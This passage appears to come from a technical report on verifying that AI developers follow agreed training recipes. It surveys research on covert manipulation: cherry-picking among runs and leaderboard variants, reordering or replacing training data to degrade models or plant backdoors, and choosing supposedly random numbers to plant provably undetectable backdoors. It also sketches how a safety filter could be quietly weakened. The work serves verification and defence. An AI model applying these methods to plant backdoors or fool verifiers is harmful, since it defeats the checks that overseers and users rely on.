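Selecting in stages also raises the limit np. The final model of the last plan is one of 10 × 100 possible combinations of a pretraining run and a branch, so the limit is 1,000p, although the developer trained only 110 chatbots. With three stages and ten attempts at each, the developer carries out only 30 stage runs and the limit is again 1,000p. An agreement that counts only finished models, or only full runs, would underestimate how much choice the developer had.

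For larger models, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of the cost of training an open language model with 32 billion weights. Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. At the same price, another pretraining run would cost about $2.3 million, and repeating the whole process 100 times would cost $275 million.

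Branches at this scale are cheap in comparison. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the post-training recipe that Chang and colleagues later used, supervised fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion weights took 50 hours on 64 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $6,400 per branch, or $640,000 for 100 branches. The version with 8 billion weights took six hours on 32 chips, or about $400 per branch. The later stages of post-training would add to these costs.

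The developer can save more compute by dropping poor runs early. Suppose it starts 100 runs, tests them after a tenth of the training and finishes only the ten most promising. This takes as much compute as 100 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9 = 19 full runs. If the early result correlates at 0.5 with the final one, the best of the ten finishers should lie about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.84 for the best of 19 runs all trained to the end. If the early result is uncorrelated with the final one, the expected best is only 1.54, the same as for ten random runs. In this example, dropping runs early gives a better expected result than finishing 19 runs once the correlation exceeds about 0.2.

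Whether refusals reach this correlation probably depends on when the developer tests. Lu and colleagues' branches were nearly equal on refusal before their last stage of training and differed clearly after it, so an early test of refusal would not have identified the winner. The accuracy of Picard's classifiers stopped rising after the 25th epoch, and the spread between seeds stayed the same from then on, which suggests that waiting too long doesn't help either.

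### Selection in ordinary practice

Developers already choose among runs for harmless reasons, and some say so openly. The Tülu team fine-tuned the smaller of its two models with five seeds. The average scores over a dozen benchmarks were 59.8 for three of the seeds, 59.9 for the default seed and 60.1 for the best. The larger model's scores varied more, with averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 for its three seeds. The team published all eight results and used the best run at each size, which for the larger model scored 0.8 points higher than the default seed.

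The team also tried "model soups", which average the weights of several runs. The best soups scored 60.2 and 72.5, about the same as the best single runs, and it did not use them. A recipe that permits averaging would give the developer more models to choose from, because five runs allow 26 combinations of two or more.

The reports on the related OLMo models describe choosing among settings, not seeds. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the team tried five learning rates in one sweep of the DPO stage and kept the best. Ettinger and colleagues likewise ran each stage of post-training several times with different learning rates and other settings. They also made two parallel runs of midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on specially chosen data, then merged and evaluated models to decide on the final checkpoints. An agreed recipe would presumably fix the learning rate, but if it gave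 a range instead, each value tried would produce another model to choose from. Ordinary development can also leave a developer with several finished runs, which it can choose among at almost no extra cost.

Researchers sometimes state in advance how they will choose which run to report. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a sweep in which researchers trained small models on artificial tasks, using five seeds for each combination of settings. They reported the run with the highest accuracy on the hardest version of each task. Because the paper states this rule, readers know that the result is a best case, which they could not tell from the winning run alone.

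Disclosure like this is rare. Choi, Kang and Ahn examined the pages of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two pages stated that the released model was the best of three seeds, and none reported how often training fails. In their random sample of 200 models, 56% of the pages named a fixed seed, and in 84% of those cases it was 42, usually the training software's default. A default seed is weak evidence that the developer did not search over seeds, and it does not rule out a search over anything else.

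Researchers can select seeds without intending to. Picard argues that those who keep adjusting a model and retain whatever scores better are also trying out seeds, even if the adjustments have no effect. Reviewers then favour the papers with the best scores, which selects again across research groups. In his ImageNet experiment, scores for a single model differed between seeds by up to about half a percentage point, which he says computer vision researchers widely regard as a significant improvement. He suspects that this selection makes many published results somewhat overstated, although he does not doubt that the methods work.

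### The private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model and publishes a ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies tested many unreleased variants there and published only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period.

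The variants may not have come from one recipe, so the case is weak evidence about seeds, but it shows how many candidates a company may test before a release. The counts are uncertain because the researchers identified the variants by asking each one which company had made it. TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark* notes that this method is not foolproof. The abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor whose own models were on the site.

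Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company gains by testing several variants, but their paper gives two incompatible results. The gain is about 100 points for ten variants in a summary box, and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. The expected gain depends heavily on the assumed spread between variants. Using the formula for the expected best run, the first result implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27.

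They also ran a small test on the site itself. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them, a gap that can only be luck in the voting. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap probably reflects a real difference as well as luck, but the stated uncertainties of roughly 20 to 30 points leave the size of the real difference unclear.

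The operators disputed most of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers picked the spread in the simulation arbitrarily. The operators calculated that a company testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gains only about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. They added that any company may submit variants, and that the scores of the identical copies agreed within their margins of error. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the 11-point estimate accounts only for luck in the voting. According to the note, real differences between variants are "not a problem" because a benchmark is supposed to help companies find their best model.

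Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon did not immediately respond to TechCrunch's questions. A Google DeepMind engineer who had criticised the study did not dispute the figure of ten Google variants and only pointed out that the team behind Gemma, Google's open model, had sent one. Weeks before the study appeared, users had criticised Meta for entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the benchmark. Meta acknowledged this, according to The Decoder, and the ordinary version did much worse. The benchmark's operators said at the time that Meta should have made the optimisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

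The operators also stressed that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison (2025) replied in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that this does not address the objection, because a company can still test dozens of models and release the one that scored highest. He asked for a note beside each leading model with the number of variants its maker had tested and their scores.

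The site still allows private variants. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested before its release has a preliminary score until it collects enough new votes. The new votes remove the luck from the score but don't change any real difference between the variants. Similarly, a verifier that retested the selected safety filter with new questions would measure it more accurately, but the filter would still let through the questions about power stations.

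## Choosing the order in which training data is presented

A developer that chooses the order of the training data can work towards a particular result while still using the agreed data, code, initial weights and number of updates. Choosing among honest runs only lets it pick from results produced by chance.

Shumailov and colleagues, who published the main study of this route in 2021, considered an outsider who interferes with somebody else's training, for example through malicious code in the software that loads the data. They tested attackers with access to the model, who can compute its loss on any example, and attackers without access, who train a small stand-in model on the same batches and use its losses instead. A developer that wants to get round its own agreement has full access, so it should do at least as well as either kind of attacker.

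### Why the order matters

Shumailov and colleagues explain the effect of order by expanding one epoch of updates around the weights at its start. For n batches, in slightly simplified notation, the result is

θₙ₊₁ ≈ θ₁ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) + η² Σ Hⱼgₖ

Here θ₁ stands for the starting weights, η for the learning rate and gⱼ for the gradient of batch j at those weights. Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives for batch j, which describes how the batch's gradient changes as the weights move. The last sum runs over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j.

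The first sum is the same in any order because it only adds up the gradients. The last sum depends on the order because it corrects for how far the earlier batches have already moved the weights. For example, swapping the first two batches changes the final weights by η²(H₁g₂ − H₂g₁).

The earlier toy model, with one weight and the examples 2 and 6, illustrates this. Its halfway steps from 0 correspond to a learning rate of 0.5, starting gradients of −2 and −6, and a second derivative of 1. The first-order part is 0.5 × 8 = 4 in either order. If 2 comes first, the correction is 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5 and the weight ends at 3.5. If 6 comes first, the correction is 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5 and the weight ends at 2.5. Both results match the step-by-step calculation exactly.

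A single swap has little effect when the learning rate is small, but an epoch of 100 batches contains 4,950 pairs of batches, so the effects can add up. The formula also omits terms of order n³η³, which depend on how the batches are arranged and can become large in a long epoch. It is therefore more useful for explaining why data order matters than for predicting the size of the effect.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with a single weight, putting the largest gradients first increases the order-dependent term on average if the gradients vary enough relative to their mean. This suggests that sorting individual examples should have a larger effect than sorting whole batches, because the average gradient of 32 random examples has the same mean as a single example's gradient but only about a sixth of the spread.

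Calculating the most damaging order from the formula would take too much compute. The researchers sorted by loss instead, because examples the model gets badly wrong usually have large gradients.

### Reordering, reshuffling and replacing

The attacks come in three types. The table shows them for six requests in batches of two.

| Type | Batches in one epoch | Does each request appear exactly once? |
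|---|---|---|
| Original order | {1, 2} {3, 4} {5, 6} | Yes |
| Reordering whole batches | {5, 6} {1, 2} {3, 4} | Yes |
| Reshuffling examples between batches | {1, 4} {3, 6} {2, 5} | Yes |
| Replacing examples | {1, 2} {1, 5} {2, 5} | No, 3, 4 and 6 never appear |

Shumailov and colleagues tested reordering and reshuffling on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set of pictures with a hundred classes) and AG News (a set of news articles in four classes). They tried four patterns: low to high loss, high to low, and two that alternate between the extremes. The next table gives the range of test accuracy across these patterns at the smallest of their three batch sizes.

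| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordering, same batches every epoch | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Reordering, new batches every epoch | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% | 90.1–91.0% |
| Reshuffling, same data every epoch | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |
| Reshuffling, new data every epoch | 10.6–35.2% | 56.6–62.4% | 49.7–88.5% |

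Across all batch sizes, reordering lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 to 25 on CIFAR-100, and made almost no difference on AG News. Accuracy fell this much only when the attacker recorded the batches from the first epoch and reused them in every later one. When the batches were new in each epoch, reordering lowered accuracy by at most about three points.

Part of the 10 to 15 points may therefore have little to do with order. The image program normally crops and rotates each picture at random in every epoch, which makes the pictures harder to memorise. An attacker that reuses the first epoch's batches also reuses their crops and rotations. The attacked networks had probably memorised their training pictures, since they classified over 99% of them correctly, compared with 95.5% after normal training. The comparison does not include a run with reused batches in random order,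 which would have separated the effect of reuse from the effect of order.

The filter recipe allows the same shuffle to be used in all three epochs. On this evidence, requiring new batches in every epoch would prevent most of the damage that reordering alone can do.

It would not stop reshuffling, which brought the network close to the 10% accuracy that guessing would achieve on CIFAR-10, with or without new data in each epoch. The table understates the damage to the attacked image networks because its figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which was usually from the first epoch, when the attacker was still collecting data. Sorting individual examples by loss produces batches that all pull the weights in a similar direction, and the network keeps adapting to the latest batch at the expense of the rest. When the researchers fitted a straight line to sorted data points, its slope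 and intercept likewise kept swinging around the right values and never settled.

A short intervention can also have lasting effects. In another experiment, the attacker interfered only in the tenth of 100 epochs. Sorting that epoch's batches from low to high loss left test accuracy three points lower at epoch 100, even after 90 epochs in random order. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because Shumailov and colleagues put the standard deviation of their image results at one to three points. Batches that each contained pictures of only one class did the most damage.

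A data order that leaves the model guessing would make it fail the verifier's test. But a developer could use a milder version to make the agreed safety training less effective, because the recipe fixes the number of updates and not how much the model learns from them. To detect this, the verifier would have to notice that the model is somewhat worse than honest training normally produces.

### A backdoor from ordinary examples

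The backdoor attack is the third type, replacement. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the data, such as pictures that carry the trigger and a false label. But a batch changes the weights only through its average gradient, and very different groups of examples can have similar average gradients.

Shumailov and colleagues therefore compute the gradient that a group of poisoned pictures would produce. They then look for ordinary, correctly labelled pictures in the training set whose combined gradient is close to it, and train the network on those. The weights change roughly as they would have with the poisoned pictures, although the network never sees the trigger during training.

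They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a trigger pattern spread over the whole picture, and measured how often the network put pictures with the trigger into the class the attacker wanted. Normal training gave 10%, the rate expected by chance, and training on poisoned pictures gave over 99%. The attack using ordinary data reached 91% with access to the model and 68% without it, with standard deviations between target classes of 13 and 19 points.

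The last two figures come from different batch sizes, so comparing them understates how much access helps in some cases. The success rates were 91% with access and 56% without it at one batch size, 77% and 49% at another, and 69% and 68% at the third.

A second trigger, made of white lines, did far worse, at 22% to 34% with access and 16% to 18% without. The researchers add that their method controls which wrong answer the network gives on inputs unlike its training data. Both triggers change a large part of the picture, and a small, inconspicuous one might not work.

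The attack hardly affected the network's accuracy on pictures without the trigger, which was 78.5% in the most successful setting, compared with 79.6% after normal training. That difference is within the variation between runs, so a verifier that tested only such pictures would not have detected the attack. The attack differs from choosing among honest runs, which practically never produce a backdoor with a trigger chosen in advance.

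#### Does it work on large language models?

Based on a search of preprints, nobody seems to have reproduced the backdoor on a large language model. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) divides backdoor and poisoning attacks into those that work through inputs, weights, inference or agents, and has no class for data order. This omission is only weak evidence, because a survey can miss things.

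The original paper includes a test on text, but with a very small classifier that averages the representations of the words in a news article. The trigger was a string of 50 commas. An attacker with access to the model succeeded 69% of the time at the smallest batch size and 5% at the largest. At the smallest size, the attack also lowered accuracy on ordinary articles by about five percentage points. Shumailov and colleagues warn that these results are specific to this classifier.

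There are arguments both for and against the attack working on larger models. The researchers expect it to become more effective as datasets grow, because the attacker has more examples to combine. However, large batches weakened it on text, and language models usually train with very large batches. The theory behind the attack also requires gradients that vary in every direction in which the weights can move, which is impossible with fewer examples than weights. A safety fine-tuning of 10,000 requests on a model with a billion weights has far too few examples. But the image networks had millions of weights and only 50,000 training pictures, so the attack evidently worked there with only a rough match to the gradients it needed.

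#### What a once-per-epoch rule stops

The published version of the backdoor attack replaces examples, so it breaks any recipe that requires every example to appear exactly once per epoch. A verifier with a reliable record of the batches can find the violation by counting how often each example appears.

Reordering and reshuffling also pass a check that each example is used once per epoch. A developer could also try to plant a backdoor without breaking that rule, by saving the examples most useful for the attack until the end of the epoch. Each of those examples would be available only once per epoch, which should weaken the attack, but Shumailov and colleagues did not test this version.

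The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a more basic objection in *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*. He wrote that anyone who can change the order of the data can presumably change the data too, so an attack through order alone did not seem like a big deal. One commenter replied that anyone can detect altered data by comparing them with the original, but almost nobody checks the order. This reply is even stronger under an agreement, because the parties have settled the dataset and can check that it is unchanged. Altering the order may then be the only attack that does not break an explicit term.

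### Steering one group's results in a single epoch

A developer may only need to make the model slightly better or worse on one kind of input, rather than give it a backdoor. A study of fairness shows that data order can do this without breaking the once-per-epoch rule.

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measured fairness by the gap between women and men in how often the network correctly or wrongly predicted a high income. The gap varied widely between runs, although overall performance was stable.

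To find the cause, they trained 50 networks with the same data order and different initial weights, and another 50 with the same initial weights and different orders. They recorded the gap at each epoch. It rose and fell almost together in networks with the same order, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 in networks with the same initial weights. The contrast also appeared with other datasets, measures of fairness and training settings.

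This differs from what Chang, Kuo and colleagues found for jailbreaks, where sharing only the data order had no measurable effect. The experiments are hard to compare because the income networks were tiny and were trained on the same data 300 times, whereas the chatbots shared an order only in pretraining and then went through another stage of training.

Ganesh and colleagues trace the variation to small groups. Few women in the data had high incomes, and the network's predictions for them were less certain. As a result, predictions changed from epoch to epoch for nearly twice as large a share of these women as of any other group. The most recent batches had the most influence. When the researchers trained 1,000 checkpoints with different histories on the same sequence of batches, the gap settled at a similar value in all of them within one epoch.

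They then designed an order by choosing a ratio of high to low incomes among women and building the last batches of an epoch in that ratio until the suitable examples ran out. They put the remaining examples at the start of the epoch in random order, so every example still appeared exactly once. One such epoch was enough to shift accuracy from one group to another, and overall accuracy changed little unless the ratio was extreme.

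When the last batches contained equal numbers of high-income and low-income women, the network became about as fair as networks trained with established methods for reducing bias. It became less fair than after normal training when those batches contained three low-income women for every high-income woman. This second order also made networks trained with two of the bias-reduction methods less fair, although the effect was smaller with one of them.

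A developer could do something similar with the safety filter. Suppose its 10,000 requests include 200 dangerous and 100 harmless questions about power stations. In the third epoch, the developer could place the dangerous ones early and the harmless ones in the last ten batches. The filter would then finish training on examples that teach it to let questions about power stations through. It is an open question whether this works as well on a filter as on census data.

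Such a pattern is easy to see if someone looks for it. Another commenter on Gelman's post suggested comparing simple statistics between batches. In a fair shuffle, the last ten of the epoch's 100 batches would contain about ten of the 100 harmless questions, so finding all of them there would prove manipulation. Finding twenty would be less clear, because a fair shuffle puts at least that many there in about one in 500 cases. A verifier that checked a thousand topics would expect to find about two such cases by chance. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers show where the randomness behind their batches came from. Verifiers would then not need to guess from the pattern.

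Ganesh and colleagues also found that the fairness gap varied about as much between the epochs of one run as between separate runs. Fifty checkpoints from a single run offered as good a selection of unusually fair models as the final models of 50 runs, with a fiftieth of the compute. If the recipe does not say which checkpoint to release, one long run may give the developer nearly as much choice as many complete runs.

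### Order effects in language models

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from Lu and colleagues, who trained two branches with opposite data orders. The branch trained on the safety text last kept more of its refusals. This fits the finding that recent batches have the most influence, but the experiment varied the order of two large blocks of text, not the detailed arrangement of examples.

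Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, studied finer-grained ordering on a model with 636 million weights. They divided a collection of Wikipedia articles into eight batches and placed each batch at each position in turn. The model remembered later batches better than earlier ones. Batches that resembled the test text improved test performance more when they came late, while the position of other batches had little or no consistent effect on it.

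They also searched for the order that would make the model best at predicting new text. With 256 batches, the best order they found gave a perplexity of 1.318, compared with 1.370 for a random order. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and 1 would mean perfect prediction. Both values are far below what language models normally reach on such text, so the difference of about 4% is more informative than the values themselves.

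To avoid a new training run for each order, Yang and colleagues train the model once and save a checkpoint after every batch. They calculate how each batch would have changed the weights at each checkpoint. To estimate the result of a new order, they add up the changes in that order and correct for the distance between the weights' new path and their original one, using the same kind of expansion as Shumailov and colleagues. When they compared many orders, this was up to 133 times faster than retraining.

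This could let a developer that wants to steer its model search over orders with much less compute than a search over seeds would take. But the preparation takes about T² gradient calculations for T batches, as many as T complete runs, so it saves compute only if the developer wants to compare more than T orders. For the GPT-2 run with 18,000 updates, the preparation would take as much compute as 18,000 runs, unless the developer treated long stretches of data as single batches.

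The estimates are also rough. With 256 batches, the better of the two versions missed the true perplexity by 0.021 on average, while random guesses within the observed range missed it by 0.047. The study did not cover refusals or any other safety behaviour.

#### When safety data enter pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when models with 1.7 billion weights saw safety data. This data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusals. The researchers introduced it at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on text considered safe.

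With ordinary text generation, harmful prompts succeeded least often when the safety data started at 20% or 60%. With a method that steers the model away from text it would tag as unsafe, an early start was best. The results are less clear for models later fine-tuned on harmless mathematics data. According to the abstract, a start at 20% to 60% worked best for these models, but the caption of the relevant chart gives 0% or 20%.

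A later start also meant less safety data in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2% across the four schedules, which shows that general tests may reveal little about the choice of schedule. A recipe that lists its data sources without fixing when each one enters, and in what amount, would leave this choice to the developer.

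#### Larger models and fine-tuning

Some effects of data order may be weaker in larger models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty in Pythia language models. The models went through the same broad phases of learning under every order. Random order made training less stable towards the end in the smaller models, but the differences between orders were smaller in the larger ones. The study measured the stability of training, so it doesn't show whether narrower behaviours, such as refusals on one topic, also become less sensitive to order as models get larger.

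In fine-tuning experiments by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, using different random data orders had a modest effect on refusal rates. A deliberately chosen order could presumably have a larger effect, but a published test of this on refusals is hard to find.

A developer would have some idea of which examples to put last. Fraser and colleagues describe earlier research which found that, among harmless fine-tuning examples, those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened refusals most. That research covered which examples to include, not when to show them. But if the most recent examples have the most effect, a developer could include everything the recipe requires and weaken refusals further by showing these examples last.

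### Ordering data for a good reason

An agreement cannot treat every deliberate order as cheating, because ordinary training also uses deliberate orders. Chatbots are trained on general text first and safety examples later. Many researchers also order the data within a stage, for example from easy to hard, an arrangement called a curriculum.

There is some evidence that choosing the order of training data helps. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), researchers took the data a model had seen up to its best checkpoint under an easy-to-hard curriculum, shuffled them and trained again. This gave better results than ordinary random training on the full set, so leaving out the hardest examples had helped. Training in the original order gave better results still, so the order itself also helped.

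In Yang and colleagues' experiments, simple curricula usually improved perplexity by about 1% or less, and sorting by length sometimes made it worse. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports larger gains from curricula that rank examples by their estimated influence on training. These beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points for one type of model and up to 4.6 for another, though the models were trained on small amounts of data. A ban on curricula would therefore reduce performance slightly for some developers and perhaps substantially for others.

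*Data Efficacy for Language Model Training* (2025) proposes to make ordering a regular step of training, in which a program scores the examples and then sorts them by score. A recipe could include and declare such a step, but a vague description would be dangerous. "Train from easy to hard" does not define difficulty, and Yang and colleagues alone compare three measures of it: the length of a text, its perplexity under a reference model, and the difference in its perplexity between a weak and a strong model. One of the attacks by Shumailov and colleagues sorts examples from low to high loss, which would also fit the description "from easy to hard".

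Each permitted way of ordering the data gives the developer another model to choose from. Combining three measures of difficulty with four sorting patterns, for example, gives twelve orders. If the effects of these orders on a hidden behaviour varied as much as those of twelve random seeds, the effect of the best order would be, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above the mean.

To prevent this, the recipe has to specify the score, the model that computes it, the sorting pattern and how ties are handled. The data then determines the order, so the verifier can compute it independently. If the model being trained computed the scores, small rounding differences could reverse two examples with nearly equal scores and change everything after them. The parties could instead compute the scores once, with a fixed model that both hold, and attach the list to the agreement.

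## Choosing the random numbers instead of drawing them

A developer can also leave the training data and their order unchanged and instead choose other numbers that the recipe expects it to draw at random. For at least one type of model, this is enough to plant a backdoor that no practical test can find, unless a widely held assumption in cryptography is false.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while running the prescribed program on the prescribed data. The developer can give the verifier the finished model, the data and the random numbers, and the verifier will get the same model by repeating every calculation. But the developer keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the model's answer to almost any input by changing the input slightly.

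In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could later sell rejected customers a tiny change to their applications that makes the model approve them, such as a different last digit in the requested amount.

The backdoor attack by Shumailov and colleagues had to repeat some examples and leave out others. This method goes further because the developer uses every example as agreed. If the recipe requires drawing the numbers from a normal distribution, the developer breaks that rule by choosing them, but the verifier cannot get usable evidence of the breach from the numbers.

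### Models built on random features

The proof concerns random Fourier features, a method that approximates a more compute-intensive family of techniques with a simple network. The network has one hidden layer, and its answer to an input x is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Each hidden unit i has a list of random weights gᵢ, drawn from a normal distribution, and a random shift bᵢ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the input values by its weights, sums the products (written ⟨gᵢ, x⟩), adds the shift and takes the cosine of the total. Training changes only the output weights wᵢ, which combine the cosines into a yes or no, so the random weights remain in the finished model exactly as the developer supplied them.

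The dishonest developer draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal but contains a pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key, a fixed list of numbers, to an input reverses the sign of almost every cosine. This reverses the answer unless the input was too close to the boundary between yes and no. The attack works with any method the recipe prescribes for training the output weights, including methods designed to make models resistant to small changes in the input.

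### What "undetectable" means

A black-box test can only send inputs to the model and look at its answers. A white-box test also has the complete model, with all its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor white-box undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] |

is negligible. Here h is an honestly trained model, h̃ is a backdoored one, and an output of 1 could stand for the verdict "backdoored". A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a parameter for the size of the problem. A difference is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c as n grows.

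Suppose a verifier receives either an honest model or a backdoored one, with equal probability. Any efficient test would give the right answer barely more than half the time. The definition includes efficient tests that nobody has invented yet, so a verifier can't expect better statistics to solve the problem.

The researchers also describe a backdoor that works in any model but meets only the black-box standard. It adds a component to the network that checks inputs for a secret digital signature, and someone who examines the network may find that component. Adding this component would also violate a recipe that fixes the network's design.

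#### The assumptions behind the proof

The result for random Fourier features assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. In this problem, an algorithm receives many random vectors y, each paired with a number z between 0 and 1. Either the z values are all random too, or each is the fractional part of γ⟨y, s⟩ plus a little noise, where s is a secret direction and γ is a fixed scale. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell these two cases apart.

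Earlier researchers showed that such an algorithm could also be used to solve certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. No one knows an efficient way to solve these problems, even with a quantum computer, and much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. A general test for the backdoor would therefore be a breakthrough in codebreaking.

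Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. It relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of detecting that random vectors vary slightly more along one secret direction, which involves only a few of their coordinates. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this guarantee is weaker. A test's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to count as negligible in the cryptographic sense.

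#### Where the proof stops

In both constructions, the random weights of the hidden layer stay fixed during training. Training a deep network changes all its weights, often over many thousands of updates. Nobody has proved that a backdoor in the initial weights would survive those updates. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave the question open.

There is some reason to doubt that the effect of designed initial weights would survive a long training run. In the jailbreak experiments by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, sharing initial weights did not make two chatbots measurably more alike in their weaknesses. Those weights were drawn at random, though, and a developer that designs its weights would try to make the effect last.

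The trigger is also harder to use on text. It adds exact amounts to the input values, which is easy with a picture or a loan application. To use it on the safety filter, the developer would have to find a wording that shifts the request's numerical representation by the required amounts.

The key is also easy to steal once the developer uses it, because the developer adds the same list of numbers every time. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor too.

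### An implementation in ordinary software

Four years after the proof, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the backdoor with two standard Python libraries and no cryptographic software (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). Their main model had 64 input values and 1,200 random features, and the key changed ten of the input values.

The backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key reversed 87% of its answers in the main experiment and 83% in a later table for the same settings. A random fake key reversed about 49%, roughly what chance would give. With a stricter setting that made the hidden pattern more exact, the real key reversed over 99.8% of the answers, while the fake key still reversed about half.

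Collins and colleagues then compared the clean and backdoored models with six statistical tests, three on the random weights and three on the models' answers. None found a significant difference at the 5% level. To check that the tests were strong enough to detect a difference, the team also ran them on two clean models and again found none. This shows only that the tests did not give a false alarm. A better check would have been to test whether they could detect a cruder backdoor.

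The experiment shows that the backdoor works and that planting it takes only ordinary programming skills. It adds little evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because that depends on the lattice problems being hard. Collins and colleagues did not examine how large the problems must be to become hard. Their keys changed 5 to 40 values, and an ordinary computer can easily solve lattice problems in so few dimensions.

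A larger key makes the lattice problem harder but the trigger easier to notice. In the main experiment, the key changed almost a sixth of the input values, typically by about two units each. If adequate protection required a key of 500 values, for example, and the trigger could change at most one input value in 500, the input would need 250,000 values, as many as a 500-by-500-pixel black-and-white picture.

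The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survives further training or whether a tester could expose it by adapting questions to earlier answers. They add that a log of inputs might reveal repeated use of the key, even if the model itself showed no sign of the backdoor.

### The extension to modern networks

In May 2026, Eggen and colleagues extended the idea to two widely used types of image classifier, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer. When the trigger was added, the backdoored models assigned 85% to 100% of the pictures from a chosen class to the class the attacker wanted. On one set of blood cell pictures, the same trigger succeeded 19% of the time on a clean ResNet and 96% on the backdoored one, and both classified 98% of ordinary pictures correctly. In other cases, the backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by up to nine percentage points.

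In this attack, the attacker inserts an extra layer before training, changes that layer's weights after training and then merges it into the output layer. This departs from the prescribed recipe, so a verifier that repeated the declared training steps would notice that the final weights differ.

Eggen and colleagues also only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. They assume the customer lacks the compute or the data to train a clean model for comparison. A verifier that holds the agreed data and code might well be able to train one.

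They describe another recent preprint, by Choudhary and colleagues, which does claim a proof for pretrained image classifiers. Its method hides the change to the weights under random noise, and the proof compares the result with a clean model that has had similar noise added. This comparison is odd for most models because developers do not normally add noise to finished weights. But if an agreed recipe included such a step, the developer could perhaps plant the backdoor by choosing the noise, while still following the recipe.

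### Other random numbers in a run

#### Initial weights

Designed initial weights can also harm a network all of whose weights are trained, although the published example is much cruder than a backdoor. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) drew initial weights at random, then rearranged them so that many units would output zero. This cut accuracy on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, from over 90% to just over 50%.

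Rearranging the weights doesn't change their average, spread or overall distribution, so a test of only these will not detect the rearrangement. A test that compares different parts of the weight matrix would detect the pattern, but only if the verifier thought to look for it.

A developer almost certainly could not get such an arrangement by trying seeds. Even in a 10 by 10 matrix of weights, the chance that the 50 smallest all land in the upper half is about one in 10²⁹.

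#### Dropout masks and sampled answers

At every update, the developer could choose the dropout mask, which sets the units that are switched off, instead of drawing it at random. It could keep the same few units on whenever a batch contains dangerous questions about power stations, and other units would then learn less from those questions. A layer with 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks for each update, far more than the 2³² possible values of a 32-bit seed.

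An attacker could also choose the random changes made to training examples, such as how a picture is cropped, instead of drawing them at random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) mentions an earlier attack that planted a backdoor by manipulating these changes.

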